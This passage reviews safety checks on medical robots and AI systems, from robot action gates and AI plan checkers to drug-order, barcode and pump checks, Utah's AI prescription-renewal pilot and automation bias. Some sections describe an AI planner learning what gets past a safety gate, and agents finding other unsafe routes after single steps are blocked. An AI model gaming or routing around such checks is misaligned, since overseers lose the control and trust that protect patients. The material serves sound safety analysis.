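When a rule simply forbids a place, a simpler method is to delete that place from the map and find the shortest remaining route. This gave the same answer as the fuller search in all 90 of the team's comparisons. The fuller search is more useful when a rule depends on what happened earlier, such as entering a room only after passing a disinfection point. Both methods rely on an accurate map, so a certificate is unreliable if someone has closed a corridor since the last update.

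### Form, procedure and physics

LabEvolver, from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, checks a wider range of errors. It is laboratory automation, not patient care. An AI model plans the work of a real robot arm that prepares chemical solutions, for example by adding acid until the pH is about 5. Each proposed action must pass three tests:

- **Form:** the request is a valid call to one of the robot's skills.
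- **Procedure:** the action fits the progress of the experiment. The gate blocks picking up the pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube.
- **Physics:** the action and any measurement it needs are feasible in the laboratory's current state.

If any test fails, the arm doesn't move, and the planner receives a record of the violation so it can try again. The same tests would suit a ward robot. "Hand over the tablet" with no patient named would fail the form test, handing it over before scanning the wristband would fail the procedure test, and reaching for a patient two metres away would fail the physics test. But a plan to give a patient a tablet they are allergic to could pass all three, because the tests don't check medical facts unless someone adds those facts to the procedure.

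### What did the tests measure?

| Design | Test set | Unsafe plans or commands blocked | Safe ones wrongly blocked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 230 written commands | 100 of 100 | 6 of 83 | Not reported |
| GARV | 28 plans on fixed maps | 14 of 14, including 12 with a hidden hazard | 0 of 14 | About 0.7 ms to test the rules; about 2 ms to search the routes in the slowest group of simulated maps |
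| LabEvolver | Real laboratory tasks, with no set of known unsafe plans | Not measured | Not measured | Not reported |

SafeGate's result is the most informative because the team compared it with other systems on the same commands. Like SafeGate, GPT-4o, an older language model, blocked all 100 unsafe commands when the team just asked it to judge them, but it also blocked 40 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier systems that test plans against rules let 26 and 39 unsafe commands through. SafeGate's structure therefore led to fewer false stops than a language model alone and fewer missed hazards than the rule-based systems. Even so, a system that misses none of 100 unsafe commands could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

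SafeGate did worse when a command was ambiguous and the right response was to ask for more information. For example, a robot might be told to take a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, but not told what is in the bottle. SafeGate asked in only 28% of these cases, whereas GPT-4o on its own asked in 91%. Information is routinely missing on a ward, so this weakness could matter more than the perfect score.

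The 230 commands also tested only the first three steps, up to the decision to authorize. In a simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, but that test included no safe tasks. The team ran the contracts, the monitor and the halt on a physical robot, but only describes the results.

GARV's 28 cases show that the mechanism works on hazards the team planted. A harder test used plans from an AI planner and rules from a separate AI system. GARV produced no verdict in five of the 14 cases because the two programs wrote the "inspect" action in different formats. The other nine included two hidden hazards, and GARV exposed both. None of the tests used a physical robot, and the paper is inconsistent about the search over all permitted routes, reporting results on small simulated maps in one place but leaving that evaluation to future work in another.

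In LabEvolver's tests with one AI model as planner, the gate blocked 15 actions during a single pH task, but only two when the planner could use records of earlier runs. The plans may have improved, but nobody can tell how many unsafe plans the gate missed without testing it on a set of plans known to be unsafe. The records include the reasons for past blocks, so the planner could also learn what gets through the gate without learning what is safe.

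Blocking unsafe steps doesn't make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of checks on AI agents. In one study of software agents that handle transactions, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study outside medicine, and the review rates most of the field's evidence as very uncertain. Still, a hospital should ask for the share of tasks completed safely as well as the share of unsafe steps blocked.

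### A humanoid assistant in simulated surgery

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on the plan with checks on movement. It uses a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to fetch instruments and supplies for a surgeon. A language model plans the work, and a vision-language-action model controls the handover.

The planner tracks the surgeon's progress separately from the robot's tasks. A task that depends on the surgeon, such as delivering gauze after disinfection, has to wait until the cameras or the surgeon's own words confirm that the earlier step is complete. If the planner predicts that disinfection is about to finish, the robot may fetch the gauze early, but it can't deliver it until that confirmation arrives. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain model, because a wrong prediction only wastes a trip.

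Three safety layers then act on the robot's movements:

- **Navigation:** the robot slows as it nears a protected area around the surgeon and stops at the edge.
- **Handover:** a second AI model watches the camera images, interrupts the movement if the surgeon comes too close, and moves the robot away.
- **Runtime supervision:** separate software stops the robot if it detects abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent shaking. The robot stays stopped until it receives an explicit external signal to resume.

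The team tested the system in simulated surgery. The supervisor was most useful where the cameras couldn't see the hazard. In five such trials, the robot responded protectively 40% of the time without the supervisor and every time with it. With only five trials, the true rate with the supervisor could still be below 60%.

The response times differed far more, at 20 milliseconds for the force-based stop and 4.8 seconds for the AI model watching the images. An arm moving at 10 cm/s would travel almost half a metre in those 4.8 seconds. An AI model this slow can help judge whether a handover should begin, but it can't be the last protection once the arm is moving.

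None of the three layers checks whether the robot is holding the right instrument. In a separate test, the robot delivered the correct object in 14 of 15 single-object trials. The team didn't report false stops or how often a task began before the surgeon was ready.

### A contract for handing over a tablet

The following hypothetical contract is for a robot that must hand a patient one tablet, due at 08:00. The contract assumes that the prescription is correct, which needs to be checked separately.

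| Condition | What the robot can sense | What it must take from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The barcode on the wristband and the name the patient gives | Which patient the barcode and name belong to |
| Drug | The barcode on the sealed packet | The drug and dose ordered |
| Time | The time now | When the dose is due and whether someone has already given it |
| Allergy | Nothing useful before the patient takes the drug | The allergy list and when staff last confirmed it |
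| Swallowing | Whether the patient is awake, upright or coughing | The latest swallowing assessment and any order to give nothing by mouth |

The guard on the handover requires all five:

G (release ⇒ identity ∧ drug ∧ time ∧ allergy clear ∧ swallowing safe)

One invariant is that the scanned packet stays in the robot's gripper until the handover, since otherwise someone could swap it. Another is that the order stays active. The robot aborts the plan if the patient starts coughing or becomes drowsy, or if somebody else reaches for the tablet.

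Suppose the robot arrives at 08:05, within the permitted half hour either side of the scheduled time. The wristband and packet match the order, no earlier dose is recorded, and the allergy list reads "none known". The patient is awake and sitting up, but the field for the swallowing assessment is empty. An AI planner might infer from an empty teacup that the patient can swallow, but the contract shouldn't accept that inference in place of a recorded assessment. The blank field fails the guard, so the robot keeps the tablet and calls a nurse.

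When the nurse enters an assessment, the robot should recheck every condition, because a doctor may have cancelled the order in the meantime. An ordinary program should check for blank fields. SafeGate relied on a language model to detect missing information, and the model often failed to request it.

Most of the checks in this contract rely on the record, much of which the robot can't independently confirm. If staff have put the wrong wristband on the patient, the barcode will match another person's order and the allergy check will use that person's list. Asking for the patient's name and date of birth would help, but a confused patient may agree with whatever the robot says. The abort conditions are no longer useful once the patient has swallowed the tablet.

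### When the checker is another AI model

A second AI model can review the plan and consider hazards for which nobody has written a rule, but both models may make the same mistake. Suppose a planner writes 10 unsafe plans in every 100, and a checker misses one unsafe plan in ten. If their errors are unrelated, an average of one unsafe plan gets through for every 100 plans written. But suppose five of the ten unsafe plans have a cause that also misleads the checker, such as a blurred label. If the checker misses all five, and one in ten of the rest, an average of 5.5 get through.

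In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), one AI model writes a plan and explains how it avoids each harm. A second model judges the plan without seeing this explanation, so a persuasive but wrong argument can't influence the verdict. The second model also looks for steps that are acceptable separately but dangerous together. The two models can still make the same mistake if they learned from similar data or use the same faulty camera image.

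Fixed rules can still approve an unsafe plan if an AI model supplies their inputs. SafeGate's decision step is an ordinary program, but it acts on hazards and unknowns listed by a language model. If the model overlooks an allergy and finds no other reason for concern, the program will authorize the command. Having a model write the formal rules is currently no safer. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of AI translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A verifier could therefore prove that a plan satisfies a mistranslated rule.

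Errors shared by the grading model and the models it grades can also distort the tests. Nakao and Takemoto used GPT-5.4 to grade responses from 72 models, including GPT-5.4 itself and earlier models from the same developer. They checked only 45 of the more than 19,000 responses by hand, and found the grades broadly consistent with their own judgement.

None of these papers measures how often a planner and an AI checker fail on the same plan. Until someone does, hospitals shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will fail. It is safer to let the AI checker object to a plan but leave approval to fixed rules applied to sensor readings and the patient's record. An objection would hold the action for a person to review. The checker could still stop safe actions, as GPT-4o did with almost half of the safe commands, but it couldn't let through an action that the rules would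 have blocked.

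## How are drug doses and treatment orders checked before they take effect?

Most of the conditions in the ward robot's tablet contract come from checks that hospitals already run on drugs. Some of these checks have been in use for decades, so researchers have been able to count errors and injuries with and without them.

### From order to patient

In a typical US hospital, a drug order goes through several steps, each with its own check. A doctor enters the order on a computer, a pharmacist reviews it, and a nurse collects and gives the drug. If the drug is infused into a vein, the nurse usually also programs a pump.

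| Link | Gate | What it compares | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Software that warns or blocks | The dose with the usual range, and the drug with the patient's allergies and other drugs | A normal dose ordered for the wrong patient |
| Pharmacy | A pharmacist's review | The order with the patient's condition and test results | Any mistake made after the drug leaves the pharmacy |
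| Bedside | Barcode scan | The wristband and the packet with the active order | A wrong order that the earlier gates have passed |
| Pump | Drug library | The programmed rate with the range for that drug | A plausible rate of the wrong drug |

Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) studied the first check, computerized order entry, in *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors*. After a Boston hospital introduced it, serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, which could have been chance. Injuries are much rarer than errors, so a study large enough to detect a drop in errors can easily be too small to detect a drop in injuries.

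Stricter checks change more decisions but also cause more false stops. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of an alert that appeared when a clinician ordered the anticoagulant warfarin together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the alert delayed needed drugs for four patients, and the researchers ended the trial early.

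Delays caused by order entry software may have contributed to children's deaths at a Pittsburgh hospital. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, found that the death rate among children transferred to the hospital rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after the software was introduced. Staff could no longer enter orders while a child was on the way, because the software required the child to arrive and be registered first. Other children's hospitals had no such rise, so the way this hospital installed the system is a more likely cause than order entry itself.

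### Barcode scanning

At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packet, and software compares both with the active orders. It warns the nurse if the drug, dose, patient or time doesn't match.

For *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (2010), Poon, Keohane and colleagues observed nurses giving 14,041 doses while the Boston hospital from the 1998 order-entry study was introducing bar-code scanning. Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses on units without scanning and 6.8% on units with it. Errors that reviewers judged capable of causing injury fell from 3.1% to 1.6% of doses. Nurses using scanning also gave fewer doses early or late, but the number of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

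This is good evidence that scanning prevents errors, although the hospital did not randomly assign units to use scanning. It is weaker evidence that scanning prevents harm, because the reviewers judged what harm an error could have done and did not count injured patients.

Scanning works only if the nurse scans the wristband on the patient. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) described 15 kinds of workaround in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes away from the bedside, and scanning a spare copy always matches the order, whoever is in the bed. Many workarounds had practical causes such as damaged wristbands, dead batteries and packets without a barcode, so a hospital can prevent some of them by fixing the equipment.

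### Smart pumps

A smart pump contains a drug library, which lists the drugs a unit uses, their concentrations and the permitted range of doses. The pump applies a soft limit, which the nurse can override after a warning, and sometimes a hard limit, which the nurse can't override.

Suppose a hospital sets a soft limit of 5 mg an hour and a hard limit of 10 mg an hour for morphine. If a nurse means to enter 4.0 but enters 40, the pump blocks the entry. If she enters 8, the pump warns her and she can continue. If she enters 4 for a patient who should receive 1, the pump starts without a warning because 4 is a normal rate for other patients.

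Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known trial, *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients*. They alternated periods with the pumps' limits on and off, covering 744 admissions of heart surgery patients. Serious errors occurred 2.0 times per 100 days of pump use with the limits off and 2.4 times with them on, a difference that chance could explain. There were 14 preventable injuries with the limits off and 11 with them on.

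The limits may have worked in some infusions despite the null result. Nurses bypassed the library in about a quarter of infusions while the limits were on, and a pump can't enforce a drug's limit if nobody has entered which drug it is delivering. The trial therefore tested smart pumps as nurses used them, and a pump with a library that was harder to bypass might have done better.

Twelve years later, bypassing the pump's drug library was still common. Schnock, Dykes and colleagues (2017) observed 1,164 infusions at ten US hospitals for *The Frequency of Intravenous Medication Administration Errors Related to Smart Infusion Pumps*. They found at least one error in 60% of the infusions, though many errors were breaches of hospital policy, such as missing labels, and they rated only five as serious enough to need extra monitoring or cause temporary harm. Some hospitals now send the order straight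 from the patient's record to the pump, and the nurse only confirms it. This prevents typing errors and stops nurses from skipping the library, but it also makes the pump more likely to deliver a wrong order exactly as written.

### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

The gates above check a dose once, before it starts. An automated insulin system has to keep checking, because a dose that was right an hour ago can be dangerous now. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes.

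The simplest version can only withhold insulin. It extends the current trend into the future:

predicted glucose = current glucose + rate of change × time ahead

Tandem's Basal-IQ system suspends insulin if it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1.2 mg/dL a minute. In 30 minutes it would be 110 − 36 = 74, so the system would suspend insulin now, while glucose is still normal. Suspending it only after a low reading would be too late, since insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours.

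*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children With Type 1 Diabetes* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared this system with an ordinary pump and sensor. The 103 participants used each at home for three weeks. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with the automatic stop and 3.2% without it, a modest but well-supported benefit. Average glucose did not rise, so false stops evidently did little harm.

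More fully automated systems also raise the insulin dose. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, followed 168 people for six months. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day for those with the automated system and stayed at 59% for the control group.

Suspending insulin is a good fallback for an hour or two. After longer without insulin, someone with type 1 diabetes starts to produce acids that can kill, so these systems limit how long they suspend delivery. Sleeping on a sensor can also cause a false low reading and an unnecessary stop. A false high reading is worse, because a system that can raise the dose may then deliver too much.

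### Stopping an opioid pump when breathing falters

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief by pressing a button that delivers a small dose of an opioid. After each dose, the pump does not respond to the button for a set period. A patient who is too drowsy to press the button also gets no more of the drug, which is a natural safeguard. This safeguard fails if a relative presses the button, if the pump also delivers a continuous background dose, or if someone has programmed the wrong drug concentration.

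An interlock connects the pump to a monitor and stops the drug when breathing becomes too slow. The worked example below uses assumed times, counted from when the breathing rate falls below the limit.

| Stage | Time taken | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor averages the breathing rate | 30 s | 30 s |
| The interlock waits to see whether the low rate persists | 15 s | 45 s |
| The message travels and the software decides | 1 s | 46 s |
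| The pump stops | 1 s | 47 s |

At a background rate of 1 mg an hour, the pump delivers about 0.013 mg of morphine in those 47 seconds. Even if a programming error made it run ten times too fast, it would deliver only 0.13 mg. A faster network would therefore make almost no difference, and the interlock can wait 15 seconds to avoid a false stop.

The drug already in the patient matters far more, because morphine's effect on breathing can keep growing for many minutes after an injection. A patient who received 1 mg just before the interlock stopped the pump may still get worse. The interlock must therefore also call a nurse, who can wake the patient, support breathing or give an antidote.

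The choice of sensor also affects the timing. A fingertip oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, which can stay normal for minutes after breathing slows if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in each breath and detects slowed breathing sooner, but patients dislike the tube at the nose and often dislodge it.

The interlock also needs a rule for what the pump does when messages stop arriving. If the pump runs until it receives a stop message, a broken cable disables the protection. A safer pump runs only while it keeps receiving permission, and each permission expires after a short time, for example, after 10 seconds. The RAVEN II's safety processor works similarly, braking when the regular signal stops. The drawback is that a loose cable also stops the pump, which can leave the patient in pain.

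Interlocks could often stop the pump unnecessarily. *Prediction of Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression on Inpatient Wards Using Continuous Capnography and Oximetry* (Khanna, Bergese and colleagues, 2020) reported at least one episode of depressed breathing in 46% of 1,335 monitored ward patients receiving opioids. Few of these patients were seriously harmed, so an interlock that reacted to every episode would stop the pump for many people who would have recovered unaided. The FDA has guidance on closed-loop devices of this kind, but the evidence that interlocks reduce deaths is much weaker than the evidence for automated insulin.

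### An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, an AI system built by Doctronic renews prescriptions for real patients. The law does not normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI system to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The permitted list had 192 entries, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The company also excluded all injectable drugs, according to co-founder Matt Pavelle in Fierce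 Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The list includes some drugs that are not low-risk. Apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, are anticoagulants, which hospitals treat as high-alert drugs. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

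A request passes through these checks:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose and matches the name.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The system asks about the reason for the drug, its effects, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
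5. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Conflicting information or a complicated case should always go to a doctor, and the patient can ask for one at any point.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor.

The second and third checks compare the patient's claim with outside evidence, much like a barcode scan. The fourth relies heavily on what the patient says, so someone who forgets to mention a new medicine or a recent fall can pass unless another record shows it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that the state considered requiring access to the patient's existing health record. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better record access among the pilot's improvements.

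The plan was to reduce human review in phases. In the first, a doctor would approve every renewal before the pharmacy received it. In the second, a doctor would review every renewal afterwards, and in the third, only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. A review a few days late could still prevent most of the harm from mistakenly renewing a 90-day supply of a familiar tablet. It would help less if the patient had just developed a bleeding ulcer and was still taking an anticoagulant.

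Under the original agreement, the first phase covered 250 patients in total. The state later required 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines, plus its own approval, before that group could advance. This is an improvement, because good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence of good results with antidepressants. But 250 renewals without a dangerous error could still occur if the true rate of such errors were about 1 in 80.

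### What the first five months showed

Utah published results from its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed these cases, which raised the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%.

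The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who found the referral too cautious in 31% of them. Every 100 requests therefore produced about nine false stops, and six or seven renewals that the first reviewer was not ready to approve. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The state was not eager for that change, which seems right while so little is known about missed hazards.

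The 97% figure is generous. Only cases in which the first doctor hesitated got a second opinion, so second opinions could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about something important. The state has started an independent evaluation, which will be more informative if the evaluators can consult patients' full records.

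About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team found weaknesses when it tried to trick the system. The state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops would prevent the system from supplying controlled substances. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

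The strongest argument for the pilot is that running out of medicine harms people. Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty getting the prescription. If the check on an anticoagulant prescription is slow, the delay can contribute to a stroke, and if it is careless, it can contribute to a bleed. The pilot has not yet measured whether patients miss fewer doses.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reassesses the patient and may adjust the dose. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) justified the refusal by noting that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers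 the concern about the first phase but not about the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Its 12-month term ended in October 2026, and in answers published late that month, the state said an extension was still undecided. Meanwhile, Utah has approved other services. August AI will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

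Nolla Health goes further and lets AI write new prescriptions, though only for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The system must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. After a serious injury or system failure, doctors go back to approving every prescription. Doctronic's agreement did not specify such an automatic fallback.

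### AI agents in simulated health records

Utah's systems handle one narrow kind of order, but researchers have tested agents that can search a whole health record and place many kinds of order. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) built *MedAgentBench*, a simulated record system with 100 patients and 300 doctor-written tasks. In one kind of task, the agent must find a patient's latest potassium result and, if it is low, order the right replacement dose.

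The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the tasks that only required looking something up, but 54% of those that required an action such as an order. That model dates from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. Some of the failures were formatting errors that would not have harmed anyone.

The benchmark scored each agent's actions but didn't check orders before they were submitted, so it doesn't show how many wrong orders such a check would have caught. A format check would reject an order with a missing field, and a dose-range check would reject ten times too much potassium. Neither would catch an agent that overlooked a low result and ordered nothing. Separate software would have to search the record for missing orders. A useful experiment would run the same agent with and without these checks and count wrong orders, missing orders and correct orders blocked.

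### From doses to cuts

Drug gates work as well as they do because a dose is a number with a known range and the pharmacy can print a barcode on the packet. Software can check the dose against the range and match the barcode to the order. Hospitals have no similar library of permitted surgical cuts, and anatomy such as a bile duct has no barcode to identify it. Whether a 5 mm cut is safe depends on what lies under the blade at that moment, which the gate has to infer from a camera or an old scan.

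Some robot actions resemble drug doses because they involve measurable quantities, such as force, electric current, milling depth or radiation, for which a designer can set soft and hard limits. A robot can also be built so that it can't skip its own checks the way nurses skipped the drug library, although staff may still avoid them by finishing the job by hand. Permission that expires also suits robots, provided the robot can stop safely when it runs out.

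A correct order doesn't guarantee that the patient receives the correct dose. A prescription of 180 rads on the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine would have passed any dose limit, but the machine delivered about a hundred times as much. Infusion pumps have a similar weakness, because a drug library checks the rate on the screen but can't detect whether someone has loaded the wrong bag.

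## When does human approval work as a check?

In most of the systems described so far, a person gives the final approval. A surgeon approves the milling plan, a nurse confirms the pump's rate, and a doctor signs off each prescription that Utah's AI system renews. These approvals protect patients only if the person would refuse a dangerous proposal. To do that, the person needs information that could reveal the error, time to examine it, the skill to recognise what is wrong, and the power to stop the action.

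The person approving an action may lack the information, time or skill to stop an error, or may not feel able to object. A doctor who sees only a recommended dose can't tell that the software overlooked a test result. A surgeon watching an arm that will reach an artery in a tenth of a second has no time to act. A junior doctor may recognise an error and still give way to a senior colleague. Hospitals assess skill when they decide who may use a robot, but the rest depends mostly on the design of the machine and on how the team works.

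### What surgeons verify before cutting bone

In their review of robots for orthopaedics and neurosurgery, Cho and colleagues divide the surgeon's checks into three groups: where the instruments are relative to the patient, whether the plan is right, and whether the robot is carrying it out correctly.

The plan is available before the operation, so the surgeon can compare it with the scan without hurrying. If AI software recommended part of the plan, the surgeon usually has to turn the recommendation into robot commands. That takes longer than letting the software command the robot directly, but it gives the surgeon another chance to spot a mistake. Methods for explaining the software's recommendations are still largely conceptual in surgical robots.

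Registration is harder to verify. Most robots carry out the plan without any independent test of it, so the surgeon has to catch errors like the four-millimetre one in the hip example.

The usual test compares the software's map with points the surgeon can identify on the patient. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes it for dental implants that a dentist places by hand using a navigation display. Before drilling, the dentist confirms the tracker on the patient is stable, checks known landmarks against the display, and makes sure nothing blocks the cameras' view. The dentist has to keep watching the tracker throughout, because even a small shift after the landmark check can spoil the alignment.

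*How I do it* describes a longer sequence for electrodes implanted deep in the brain. The team scans the patient in the operating room and uses a marker at the front of the head to estimate the robot's accuracy. They then define a virtual sphere that restricts the arm's movements and run a test trajectory before implanting anything. The test run is an especially good check because it tests the whole process, from the scan to the arm's movement, while an error is still harmless.

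*Robot-assisted three column trans-intervertebral osteotomy by combined navigated trajectories* adds a check by touch. On a synthetic spine and a cadaver, the surgeon selected each planned path, waited for the arm to move into position, and gently twisted the drill guide to check that it was firmly seated. X-rays of wires in the drilled holes then confirmed their positions. The X-rays are better evidence than the navigation display because they don't depend on the registration.

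Someone still has to read the images correctly, and people did not do so reliably in the spine experiments described earlier. Better displays may help. Cho and colleagues cite a system for drilling into vertebrae that combined augmented reality, force feedback and a model of the surgeon's visual attention. It outperformed full control by either the surgeon or the robot.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist applies to all operations, with or without a robot. Its 19 items are checked at three points, which *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* lists as before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and at the end of the procedure. At the second point, called the time-out, the team stops to confirm the patient, procedure and site. This pause is a gate on a high-consequence action, provided that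 someone who notices a problem can delay the incision.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), the first large study of the checklist, compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control hospitals, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

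Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 of them and found no significant benefit. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. These results are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with the halving in the first study.

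One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals introduced the checklist quickly and with little organised support. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts this with South Carolina, where a sustained statewide programme achieved a 22% reduction in mortality. But hospitals in South Carolina chose whether to take part, and those that did may have been improving anyway.

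Another explanation is that teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported almost complete compliance, which the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape thought unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. His doubt is reasonable, since *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* cites a study of 11,151 patients in which teams fully completed the checklist for only 39%.

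The original gains may also have come partly from changes in how teams worked together, a debate described in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Ontario's initial complication rate was also about a third of the first study's, which left less room for improvement. The evidence can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a completed form is poor evidence that a check is working. The same caution applies to a robot's log of approvals.

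### Double-checking drugs

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-alert drugs. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the answer before seeing or hearing the first nurse's. If the first nurse says "this is 4 mg, isn't it?", the second is likely to look for 4 mg and find it.

Independent checks are rare. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 doses, but only 36 of those, or 1%, received an independent one. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Double-checking made no significant difference to the error rate where policy required it, but errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check on their own initiative. Perhaps nurses pay more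 attention to checks they request themselves.

A second nurse can be effective under better conditions. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of nurses in a simulation. All the pairs who double-checked noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who relied on a single check. Only 33% and 9%, respectively, noticed a wrong dose based on the patient's weight. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but can detect a wrong dose only by redoing the calculation, which is even harder when an approval screen shows the answer without the inputs.

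### When the AI's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

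Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. The comparison group had good advice, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the lack of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that isolates the harm. In it, wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below what they achieved without AI.

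Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to make their approval a reliable check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

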